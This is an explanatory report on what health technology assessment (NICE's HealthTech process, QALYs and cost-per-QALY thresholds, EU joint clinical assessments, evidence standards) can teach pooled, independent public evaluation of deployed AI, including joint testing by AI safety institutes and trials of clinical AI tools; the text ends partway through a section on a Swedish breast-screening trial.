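# Lessons from health technology assessment for pooled independent evaluation of deployed AI

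## What health technology assessment is

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured judgement of how a health product's benefits, harms and costs compare with those of the care patients already get. Health systems use it to decide which drugs, devices, tests and software are worth using or paying for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work. The government founded NICE in 1999, partly because a patient's chance of getting a medicine seemed to depend on where they lived. In NICE's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), its chairman, Sharmila Nebhrajani, gives much the same reason for the recent expansion of its work on devices and software.

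### Three decisions about one product

Three decisions about a health product are easily confused. A regulator decides whether a company may sell it. An HTA body decides whether it is worth using, by comparing it with current practice (the comparator) and asking whether any gain justifies the cost. A payer decides whether to fund it. In Britain the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In England the HTA body is NICE and the payer is the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), through its national and local purchasing bodies.

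The extent to which an HTA body's advice binds the payer varies, even within NICE. Medicines mostly go through NICE's technology appraisal programme, and regulations oblige NHS bodies to fund whatever it recommends, normally within three months (NICE, 2022). Devices, diagnostics and digital tools mostly go through a separate HealthTech programme, whose guidance carries no such obligation. Hospitals may also buy lawfully sold devices that NICE has never evaluated, and many do. In February 2026, NICE and its partners launched a National Healthtech Access Programme, which gives a few high-impact products the same funding mandate as medicines. Its first topics include AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer.

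The decisions can fall years apart. CaRi-Heart is an AI tool that looks for inflammation of the coronary arteries in routine heart scans. NICE published its first guidance on the tool, *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease*, in March 2023 and went back to the evidence in November 2025. On 2 December 2026 it recommended the tool for people who have a cardiac CT scan after chest pain. NIHR Oxford BRC, one of the tool's research backers, announced the news in *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. "Approved" is ambiguous here, because the maker, Caristo Diagnostics, was already selling CaRi-Heart in the UK and the rollout across NHS hospitals was still to come.

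Devices and software often go on sale with far less clinical evidence than drugs, because regulators require less. A drug company normally has to run randomised trials first. But in the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk device can usually get it to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold, and in the EU, makers of the lowest-risk devices certify their own products. Kanakapura Sriranga, Vasey and colleagues (2026), in *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment*, call it commonplace for companies to market devices without enough evidence to judge their relative effectiveness or cost-effectiveness. They attribute this mainly to makers lacking the funding or financial incentive to produce the evidence. The EU's 2017 device law was meant to narrow the gap, but in their view it only partly did, arguably because it gave no specific guidance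 on how to evaluate a device. Vendors also keep updating software after release, so a trial of one version may be a poor guide to later ones.

Their paper is an opinion piece in favour of a staged framework that they are developing themselves, so it deserves some caution. But NICE's own experience supports their view. In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, presented at a conference in November 2026, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues at NICE counted 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations since 2010, six of which were still running. NICE had used its early use route for 28 of the 33 evaluations. This route is for products still short of evidence and can allow conditional use while the company gathers more. In 15 of the 27 finished evaluations, the essential gap was in evidence of effectiveness, because nobody had compared the product with standard care or the studies had not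 followed patients for long enough.

NICE nonetheless recommended routine or conditional access to at least some of the products in 23 of those 27 evaluations. An evaluation counts toward the 23 even if only one of a dozen competing products received a conditional recommendation, so the figure is not a pass rate for products. The 236 technologies include smartphone apps and web platforms, and not all of them use AI. NICE says it has published 17 evaluations of AI-based medical devices since 2023.

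### One assessment, step by step

Cardiac rehabilitation helps people recover from heart problems and lowers their risk of further problems, but uptake is low. Several companies sell digital platforms that deliver it remotely, and NICE assessed a group of them together in *Digital platforms to support cardiac rehabilitation* (2025). NICE (2025) now sets out the rules for such assessments in its HealthTech manual, published in July of that year and revised in December.

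First, a single board of senior NICE staff chooses topics for the whole organisation, with national health priorities in mind. Companies can propose products, but they do not control the list, and NICE will not drop a product from an assessment just because its maker asks.

NICE then spends about ten weeks on the scope, the document that sets out which products will be assessed, for which patients, for what use and against what comparator. Staff consult clinicians, patients and companies as they draft it. Most scopes cover several competing products, as the rehabilitation one did. The committee can later recommend a product only for the uses that the scope describes.

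The evidence review typically takes 12 to 30 weeks. NICE may do it in-house, but if the evidence is extensive or complicated, an external assessment group (EAG) does it instead. The EAG is an outside research team that writes a protocol from the scope, reviews the studies and often builds an economic model. Companies answer NICE's requests for information and evidence rather than submitting a dossier in a form they choose. (NICE's separate evidence standards framework describes what digital products should be able to show.) If a company does not answer, its product stays in the assessment, and the missing information may affect the recommendation. Once the EAG has finished its report, each company with a named product has ten working days to point out factual errors. NICE normally also offers these companies a working copy of the economic model.

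The report goes to an independent committee of clinicians, patient representatives, academics and people from industry. Up to about ten experts typically advise the committee on a topic. They answer questions in the meeting, then leave before the committee decides on its recommendations in private.

NICE publishes the draft guidance and gives stakeholders and the public 15 working days to comment. It normally takes no new evidence at this stage, though it can make exceptions. In the rehabilitation case, one commenter raised a paper about the people registered on one of the platforms. According to NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, the committee discussed the paper at its second meeting and noted that many of those people had not come through a heart failure or rehabilitation team.

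Four outcomes are open to the committee in a routine HealthTech assessment:

- the product can be used;
- it can be used for a fixed period while the company collects more evidence;
- it needs more research before the NHS funds it;
- it should not be used.

In August 2025 NICE announced conditional recommendations for six rehabilitation platforms, and it published the final guidance on 4 December. Before HealthTech guidance becomes final, stakeholders have 21 days to object, but only on the grounds that NICE broke its published process or made a factual error.

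### Assessment and appraisal

The EAG and the committee do different jobs. Assessment is the analysis of the evidence: finding the studies, judging their quality, estimating effects and costs. Appraisal is the committee's judgement of what to recommend in the light of that analysis. The EAG offers a preferred estimate, which it calls the base case, and the committee may adopt it, give it little weight or prefer another. It also weighs matters that the model handles badly or leaves out, such as health inequalities and the consequences of being wrong. (NICE's "technology appraisal" programme, confusingly, contains both jobs.)

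This division is also why the grounds for objection are narrow. NICE must correct factual errors, such as a misquoted statistic in the guidance. But a vendor cannot use the objection process to reopen the committee's judgements, such as its decision to trust one published statistic over another.

Germany gives the two jobs to separate institutions. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) analyses the evidence. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which includes representatives of doctors, hospitals and insurers, decides what the statutory health insurers must cover. Unusually for a regulator, Germany's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) also decides which health apps go on the list that those insurers pay for. In France, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) rates the benefit of drugs and devices and advises the state on reimbursing them. Canada's Drug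 Agency (CDA-AMC) assesses drugs and devices and advises the country's public drug plans outside Quebec. EU countries have also begun to do some clinical assessments jointly.

### The QALY and the cost of gaining one

NICE's committees have to compare a rehabilitation app with a cancer drug, or at least spend from the same budget on both, so they need a common unit of benefit. That unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by the quality of the person's health. The weight is 1 for full health, 0 for dead, and below 0 for states that people consider worse than death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. The weights come from a questionnaire about how a person's health affects daily life.

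The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a product divided by the extra QALYs it brings, both measured against the comparator:

ICER = (cost with the product − cost with the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the product − QALYs with the comparator)

Take an invented AI tool that reads heart scans, and a hospital that scans 1,000 patients. The licence costs £150,000, and the extra preventive drugs that doctors prescribe because of the tool cost £90,000. Ten patients avoid a heart attack that they would otherwise have had. Each avoided heart attack saves £6,000 in hospital care and lets the patient live the next eight years at a quality of 0.85 instead of 0.75, a gain of 0.8 QALYs. The net extra cost is £240,000 minus £60,000, or £180,000. The gain is 8 QALYs, so the ICER is £22,500 per QALY. (A real model would also discount future years and allow for deaths.)

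Whether a given cost per QALY is good value depends on the programme. In the HealthTech programme, NICE generally treats anything below £20,000 per QALY as cost-effective, and the committee needs an increasingly strong case as the figure rises towards £30,000 and beyond. Technology appraisal used the same range until April 2026, when NICE raised it to between £25,000 and £35,000 after a government decision. NICE's published answers about the change confirm that the increase covers medicines, and that it covers a device or digital tool only if the product goes through technology appraisal. NICE had proposed extending the increase to all its guidance, but that decision is the government's, and it had not extended the increase when NICE published those answers.

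With the same evidence and price, the invented tool would therefore fall below the lower figure in technology appraisal and above the lower figure in the HealthTech programme. Neither figure is a strict cut-off. In technology appraisal, the committee could normally recommend the tool on the cost estimate if it believed that estimate. In the HealthTech programme, it would also have to consider explicitly how certain the estimate is and whether the tool has benefits not captured in the model.

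The thresholds represent the care that other patients lose when the NHS funds something new. Because the NHS budget is fixed, spending £180,000 on the tool leaves £180,000 less for other care. If the NHS can buy a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, other patients lose 9 QALYs. The tool produces 8, so patients as a whole are 1 QALY worse off. If a QALY elsewhere costs £25,000, other patients lose 7.2 QALYs and patients as a whole gain 0.8. NICE acknowledges that it lacks the information to know the true figure, which is one reason it uses a range.

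The number of heart attacks avoided matters more than the choice of threshold. With every other figure in the example held fixed, the ratio changes like this:

| Heart attacks avoided per 1,000 patients | Net extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £210,000 | 4.0 | £52,500 |
| 8 | £192,000 | 6.4 | £30,000 |
| 10 | £180,000 | 8.0 | £22,500 |
| 11 | £174,000 | 8.8 | about £19,800 |

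Vendors of devices and software have often not measured what is in the first column. For CaRi-Heart, NIHR Oxford BRC reports that the tool could prevent 12 per cent of cardiac deaths among people who have the scan, but this figure comes from modelling by the Oxford team that developed the tool. According to the same announcement, about half of the more than 1,600 participants in an NHS pilot started a statin or moved to a higher dose after the tool's analysis. Greater statin use may well reduce deaths, but an assessor needs either longer follow-up or an assumption to estimate by how much.

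For software that changes often, NICE's analysts can run the calculation in reverse to find how well the product must perform to stay cost-effective. In the example, it must prevent about 11 heart attacks per 1,000 patients to be cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. NICE can include such a figure in its guidance as a level that later versions must maintain.

Government departments, companies and schools now buy AI models much as hospitals buy software, with the product already on sale and the vendor still changing it. One shared, independent public evaluation might serve all these buyers. It could use the arrangements that health technology assessment (HTA) bodies have built for setting evidence standards, approving products conditionally, monitoring them after release and obtaining vendors' data. Whether this would work for AI depends partly on how well each arrangement has worked in health.

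## The argument for evaluating AI once for many users

"Pooled", "independent" and "public" describe different properties of an evaluation. An evaluation is pooled if many buyers share its cost and findings. It is independent if the vendor does not control its methods, conclusions or publication. It is public if anyone can read the findings, whether or not a public body did the work.

An evaluation can be independent, pooled or public without being the other two. If a hospital tests a scan-reading tool on its own patients and doesn't publish the results, its evaluation is independent but neither pooled nor public. Test scores that a vendor posts for its own product are only public. If ten insurers split the bill for a confidential report whose wording the vendor can veto, the report is only pooled.

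The usual argument for a shared evaluator is about cost and skill, so it supports pooling evaluations but doesn't show that they should be independent or published. Buyers also need the evaluator to be independent, so that they have reason to believe the result, and the evaluation to be published, so that they can check it.

### The premises

The argument is that a shared body would evaluate AI products better and more cheaply than each buyer could alone. Many buyers face the same question about the same product, and once somebody has answered it, the others can reuse the answer. A single buyer also usually lacks the skill to test an AI product well, access to the vendor's data, and the bargaining power to get that access.

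There is good evidence that buyers in health care duplicate each other's work. In *The Early Experiences of Health Technology Assessment Bodies*, Alshaikh, Walsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed officials from HTA bodies in 11 European countries. One official described many cases in which several countries had assessed exactly the same technology. Duplication also burdens vendors. In *Shaping the Future of DHT Assessment*, Mezei, Tsiasiotis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 developers of digital health products and held interviews and focus groups with 29 industry representatives. The developers complained that requirements differ from country to country, and the burden fell hardest on small firms. Companies have an interest in reducing paperwork, but their complaint matches the official's account.

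The same officials supported the premise about skill and bargaining power. One from a small country hoped that joint reports would cover work its own team was too small to do. Another expected that countries acting together would put more pressure on manufacturers to be open, at least for drugs.

For AI, the doubtful premise is that many users can reuse the same evaluation. Two buyers of the same model may use it for quite different jobs and so need answers to different questions. Even when they need the same answers, somebody has to collect them. *Do we need a 'What Works Centre' for public sector AI?* (Parker, 2025) cites a finding by the UK parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the government had no systematic way of gathering and spreading the lessons of its AI pilots.

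A shared body can also improve evaluation without making it cheaper. Many buyers of AI now spend little or nothing on evaluation, so a shared body would save them little or no money, but it might still be worth having.

### When pooling saves money

Suppose that N buyers would each pay c for a full evaluation of the same product. A shared evaluation costs C, and each buyer then pays d for a local top-up, which checks whatever the shared one could not settle for that buyer. Separate evaluations cost N × c in total, and the pooled arrangement costs C + N × d. Pooling saves money when

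C < N(c − d)

In an invented example, 40 councils are considering the same AI assistant for drafting replies to housing applicants. A full evaluation would cost each council £60,000. A shared evaluation costs £600,000, because it covers more kinds of letter and applicant than any one council would test. Each council then spends £15,000 testing the assistant with its own letters and software. N(c − d) is 40 × £45,000, or £1.8 million. After subtracting the £600,000 for the shared evaluation, pooling saves £1.2 million.

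| Councils | Top-up per council | Total if separate | Total if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | £15,000 | £2.4 million | £1.2 million |
| 40 | £50,000 | £2.4 million | £2.6 million |
| 14 | £15,000 | £840,000 | £810,000 |
| 10 | £15,000 | £600,000 | £750,000 |

The saving depends as much on the cost of the top-up as on the number of buyers. With 40 councils, the saving disappears once the top-up reaches £45,000. If the top-up costs as much as a full evaluation, there is no saving however many buyers there are.

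N is also easy to overstate, because it includes only councils that would otherwise have paid for a full evaluation and that accept the shared one in its place. If ten of the 40 would have tested the assistant and the rest would have bought it without testing, the last row of the table applies. Pooling then costs £150,000 more than before, though the other 30 councils get an evaluation they would not have had. If councils commission their own full evaluations anyway, the shared one is an extra expense.

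Software updates raise C, the cost of the shared evaluation. If the vendor replaces the underlying model twice during the contract and the shared body repeats its whole evaluation each time, C triples to £1.8 million. The saving is then zero, assuming each council would have tested only once on its own and supplements the shared evaluation only once.

### The European Union's joint assessments

European countries first tried pooling HTA voluntarily, through a network called EUnetHTA. *European Collaboration in Health Technology Assessment (HTA)* (Erdös, Ettinger and colleagues, 2019) credits the network with practical tools and methods that more than 70 agencies shared. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021), however, describes the voluntary work as inefficient and says countries made little use of the joint reports. National bodies went on assessing the same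 products at about the same time, so in the formula's terms the network incurred C while N stayed small.

The Regulation replaced this with a legal duty, which took effect in January 2025. Its main product is the joint clinical assessment, a single EU-level report on the clinical evidence for a drug or device. A Coordination Group of member states' representatives, mostly from HTA bodies, oversees the work and appoints an assessor and a co-assessor from different countries. The countries first agree the scope: the patients, the product, the comparators and the health outcomes. The scope has to meet every country's needs, so it may list several comparators. The company then submits one dossier to the EU, and national bodies may not ask for the same material again. The company can correct factual errors in the draft report but may not comment on the results.

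The report covers the health problem, the product's technical features, and its safety and effectiveness relative to the comparators, including how certain those effects are. It may not include a judgement on whether the product is worth having, a ranking of the health outcomes or a recommendation on which patients should get it. Countries make those judgements themselves, along with the economic, ethical, organisational, social and legal parts of HTA and all decisions on price and funding. This is because the EU treaties leave health spending to member states, and because a product's added value depends on the care it would replace, so a comparator that matters in one country may be irrelevant in another. Germany separates assessment from appraisal in much the same way.

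Countries may also run extra clinical analyses, such as for other patient groups or comparators. These are the top-ups in the formula, and the Regulation does not limit their cost. It requires countries to give the joint report "due consideration", which means putting it on file and considering it in any national HTA, but they don't have to agree with it. According to *Health technology assessment (HTA)*, the European Parliament's summary of how the law came about, Parliament wanted binding use of the reports and had to compromise.

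The scheme began with cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapy, and expands to most other new medicines in 2028 and 2030. In *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, Barbuto (2026) counted 18 joint assessments begun by late June. Fourteen were still running, three had stopped early and one, on the childhood brain tumour drug tovorafenib, was complete. Ireland's drug assessment centre wrote that report with Germany's IQWiG, according to the Beneluxa Initiative's *Beneluxa statement on first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) reports* (2026), which welcomed the first three published reports in July. The Coordination Group had planned to start about 50 drug assessments in 2026, according to a notice carried by the Cypriot site EOC. The scheme was therefore well behind plan at midyear, though Barbuto expected the number of assessments to rise steeply.

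Nobody yet knows whether joint assessment saves money. pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice*, a trade-press review of the first reports, says it is too early to tell how national bodies will use them. Spony (2026), in *HTA Regulation*, told patient and clinician groups that the Commission's report on the Regulation is due in January 2028.

### High-risk devices

The EU extended joint assessment to medical devices in 2026. Only high-risk devices and diagnostic tests that an EU expert panel has already considered are eligible, and the Commission selects from these. One of the six possible grounds for selection is that the device contains AI software. Countries may cooperate voluntarily on high-risk software outside the scheme.

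The Coordination Group has started small. On 22 June it recommended its first two devices for assessment, both cardiovascular implants, without naming them publicly (Filmore, *Devices Selected for EU Tech Assessments*, 2026). In *EU Joint Clinical Assessment for medical technologies* (2026), the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe objects that it is hard to predict which devices the group will choose and when. It also calls for "proportionate" evidence requirements, as one would expect of an industry body. A less self-interested source, *Supporting the Implementation and Addressing the Challenges of the EU HTA Regulation* (2026), questions whether one set of methods can serve both drugs and devices, given how much their life cycles and evidence differ.

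The interviews by Alshaikh and colleagues are the best account of what HTA bodies think of joint device assessment. They took place between January and April 2025, before any of these assessments had begun, so they record preparations and expectations. The team invited bodies in 30 countries and 11 took part, possibly the keener ones. All the interviewees said they would use a joint report if it was ready when they needed it.

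Several interviewees doubted that the joint European report would be useful to their countries. Some countries decide on devices in a fixed annual cycle set by law, and one official who had added up the statutory deadlines concluded that the report would come too late. Others worried that the comparators in the joint scope would not suit their country. The joint report also covers a single product, while several countries fund a whole class of devices or the procedure that uses them. One interviewee mentioned the common criticism that joint reports do not give answers, which is a consequence of leaving out value judgements. Officials from small bodies pointed out that writing the joint reports would take staff away from national work.

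Timing looks like the most serious of these problems for AI, because a vendor may replace a model before a slow joint evaluation of it is finished. If every buyer has already decided by the time the report comes out, N is zero, even if the report is good.

### A What Works Centre for AI

The AI proposal that most resembles an HTA body comes from Britain, where What Works Centres gather and review evidence for areas of public policy such as education and crime prevention. NICE is the oldest of them. Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, proposes a new centre for AI in public services. It would start from a public-sector problem, such as slow benefits decisions or fraud, and compare AI tools with other ways of tackling it. It would assess value for money and effects on professionals as well as time saved. It would also keep a repository of use cases so that departments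 could learn from each other, and coordinate reviews of tools that several sectors use.

Parker's proposal resembles HTA because it requires a comparator. Most AI testing measures what a model can do, but a benefits office needs to know whether the model works better than hiring more staff. Parker notes that NICE has hundreds of thousands of studies to draw on. A centre for AI would find far fewer and would have to produce or commission many of its own, so its C would be high at first. Her article gives no budget and doesn't specify how independent the centre would be, although she says that its power to reassure the public depends on its independence.

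An earlier proposal, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), argued that the few outside evaluators then working with leading AI companies were all focused on extreme risks and neglecting others. It proposed an international consortium that would have set priorities and divided up the work. AI developers would have been members, which helps cooperation but makes independence harder to maintain.

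### Joint testing by AI safety institutes

Governments have already pooled some testing through the international network of AI safety institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises. The network began in November 2024 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

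Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports to work out who did what in each:

| Exercise | What it tested | Leads, all of which ran models | Other members recorded as running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | One model on three benchmarks | US, UK, Singapore | None named |
| February 2025 | Two models in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia |
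| July 2025 | AI agents: data leakage, fraud, cybersecurity | Singapore, UK | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

In the multilingual part of the second exercise, Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. The exercises mainly aimed to improve testing methods and had no comparator in the HTA sense, so a buyer could not use them to decide whether to adopt a product. They do show how governments divide the work of joint testing.

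Adan and colleagues analyse that division with a framework they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Access means the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, and for how long. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose its targets, run and repeat its tests, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval. An institute that is free of the vendor can still fall short of this standard if it depends on another institute's platform.

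They applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and to 29 records of an institute's part in a joint exercise. Three researchers independently coded all the African projects, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

In all three joint exercises, the leads also ran the models. Two members, Kenya and Canada, have no recorded model runs in any of them. Kenya's role did grow, as it annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. However, Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Only two of the African projects reached high independence, and both controlled their design and infrastructure. Projects that controlled only their design reached partial independence at most.

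That last finding is partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, because they count being able to run the tests as part of independence. Their evidence also comes only from documents. A report may leave out a participant's work, and Canada, a rich country, may have been happy to specialise in translation and analysis. The records therefore show that joint testing left some members without a documented way to test for themselves, but not that anyone kept them from having one.

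### Local context

A common objection to pooling is that results depend on where and how people use a product. In the multilingual exercise, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points. A buyer in Nairobi who compared only their English scores could miss a gap that large. The network's members now agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

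The European answer is to pool only the evidence that applies across countries, publish it against several comparators and leave the rest to each country. Local context raises d in the formula, but the objection defeats pooling only when d gets close to c, which it need not. One of the 12 African projects took a fetal ultrasound model trained in Spain and tested it on scans from 120 patients in five African countries. After the researchers adapted the model using a few local patients, it was highly accurate, and the work needed only one ordinary graphics card. But the adaptation took few resources for a team in Spain that already had the expertise. The African hospitals supplied scans and did none of the analysis.

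### Shared errors

When many users rely on one evaluation, a mistake in it affects them all. Suppose that each of the 40 councils has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault in the housing assistant. If they test separately and their mistakes are unrelated, about four will miss it on average, and the others could warn them. If they rely on one shared evaluation with the same error rate, the average is still four, but there is a 90 per cent chance that no council misses the fault and a 10 per cent chance that all 40 do, in which case none could warn the others.

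A better-equipped shared body should make fewer mistakes. At an error rate of 4 per cent, the average number of councils given a wrong result falls to 1.6. Separate evaluations are also less independent if all 40 councils rely on the same figures from the vendor. A shared evaluation could still be wrong for every council at once, so it needs people who are able to contradict it.

In the third joint exercise, the AI models that scored the tests disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model. The disagreement was mostly worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Without the human reviewers, those errors would have gone into the results. The EU relies partly on publication to expose mistakes. According to Becaris Publishing, it released the company's dossier and the exchange over factual corrections along with the report of its first joint assessment,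 which lets outsiders check the assessors' work. A mistake about a product's weaknesses could be repeated across countries, because a weakness recorded in a joint report can follow the product into every later national appraisal, as pharmaphorum points out.

### Who sets the agenda

Whoever pays for the platform and writes the scoring guide can end up deciding what counts as a risk. The findings of Adan and colleagues give this objection some support. Kenya got its fraud tasks into the third exercise, but the scoring system was designed elsewhere and worked poorly in Kiswahili. Kenya also has no documented right to run the tasks again.

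The EU has formal protections. When the Coordination Group cannot reach consensus, each country has one vote on technical matters, whatever its size, and a joint report can record scientific dissent. Fifteen countries had supplied assessors or co-assessors by June 2026. But a vote is of limited use to a body with no staff to spare, and several of the officials Alshaikh and colleagues interviewed worked for such bodies.

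For joint AI testing, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and get computing and model access directly instead of through the lead. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build. These changes would raise C, since several institutes would maintain what one maintains now. In the council example, C could almost triple before pooling stopped saving money. A network of ten members could absorb a smaller increase, and its smaller members would probably need someone else to pay.

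## What evidence HTA bodies ask for

Buyers can share one evaluation only if they agree on what evidence a product needs. Buyers of health software long had no such agreement. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) describes how NHS England commissioned a common standard from NICE. The team first looked for an existing standard to adopt, but none of the eight published frameworks it shortlisted set out the evidence that a product must have. So NICE wrote its own, with the help of 13 workshops for companies, clinicians, buyers and academics.

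NICE published its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* in 2018. Its guiding idea is that evidence should be in proportion to the harm a product could do and the money it could cost. In August 2022, NICE extended the framework to cover AI that keeps learning after release. NHS buyers don't have to follow the framework, but companies can use it to see what evidence a buyer may reasonably ask for.

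### Tiers and standards

NICE sorts products into three tiers by intended purpose, meaning the use, users and setting the company declares. Tier C has four groups.

| Tier | What the product does | Example | Evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no health effect measurable in individual patients | Electronic prescribing that gives no advice about the patient | None under standard 14 |
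| B | Helps people communicate, keep a health diary or learn about healthy living | Messaging app, mood diary | None under standard 14 |
| C: inform | Supplies information for a later decision | Blood pressure log that a clinician reviews later | Real-world evaluation, or an accuracy study for diagnostics |
| C: drive | Helps clinicians to diagnose, triage or choose the next step | Heart-rate analysis as an aid to diagnosis | At least one high-quality study showing better results, such as accuracy or time to diagnosis |
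| C: diagnose | Detects a condition so that staff can act at once | Scan analysis in acute stroke | At least one high-quality study, such as an accuracy study |
| C: treat | Provides therapy | App that rouses a sleeper whose breathing stops | At least one high-quality study of the product's effect on patients, preferably randomised |

There are 21 standards in five groups. Nine design standards cover matters such as safety rules, training data, bias and how closely a professional supervises the output. Four value standards ask the company to describe the product's purpose, how the service works now, how it would work with the product, and the expected difference in health and cost. Three performance standards cover effectiveness, results in routine use, and a plan for tracking use and performance over time. Two economic standards cover the effect on the budget and, for products that are expensive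 to adopt, cost-effectiveness. Three deployment standards cover data requirements, training and whether the product can handle the expected number of users.

Seventeen of the standards apply to tier A, 20 to tier B and all 21 to tier C. Only tier C products must meet standard 14, evidence of effectiveness, which is usually the most expensive. A messaging app needs a successful pilot, while an app that claims to treat insomnia needs a study comparing its users' outcomes with those of patients given an option that the NHS already offers. NICE also tolerates less uncertainty where a mistake could kill or disable someone, so two products in the same group may need different amounts of evidence.

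### The chain of evidence

HTA evidence standards rest on four linked claims: the product gives accurate results, those results change what people do, the changed decisions lead to better outcomes than current practice does, and the improvement is worth its cost. Each claim needs its own evidence because a product can meet one and fail the next.

NICE states that accuracy alone does not show that diagnostic software is clinically useful. A company may have to link its accuracy results to other studies, including studies of other products, that report what happens to patients after diagnosis. If earlier research has already established this, the company may not need to run its own trial.

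Even accuracy can drop when a product moves from the vendor's data to a hospital's. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' diagnoses, reports that in a later check on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

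An accurate tool can also fail to improve decisions. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and some with only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the doctors had trouble using a model that already outscored them.

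Medical students may gain more from a language model than qualified doctors do. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. Perhaps they had more to learn from the model, or trusted their own first guess less. Either way, an evaluator has to measure a tool's effect on the people who will use it.

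The effect may also be harmful. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, the researchers presented their own suggestions as an AI's and made some of them wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but it does not measure how much harm this does in practice, because the fake AI was wrong far more often than products in clinical use.

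A tool that helps clinicians may still not improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that measured a language model's effect on patients. Researchers in Kenya randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors, to use the electronic medical record with or without the model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the assisted group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the model, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial showed no clear benefit. It also found no sign of harm from the model.

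Many trials measure only an intermediate outcome. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI prompts raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

The option with the largest health gain may not be the best value. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses an economic model to compare ways of reading mammograms. AI working alone reduced missed cancers from 144 to 85 and gave the most quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). It also produced 4,097 false positives and added S$1.35 million to costs, or about S$18,700 for each QALY gained. Using AI to assist radiologists had the most favourable economic profile.

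### A trial of AI in breast screening

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening goes further along the chain of evidence than most. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as was standard practice. In the other group, AI software sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

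With the AI, radiologists found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it. This share is the sensitivity of screening. Its denominator includes interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, respectively. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers found at screening, was therefore 6.4 ÷ 7.95, or 80.5 per cent, with the AI and 5.0 ÷ 6.76, or about 74 per cent, without it. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 ÷ 8.16, or 78.4 per cent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more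 cancers at screening.

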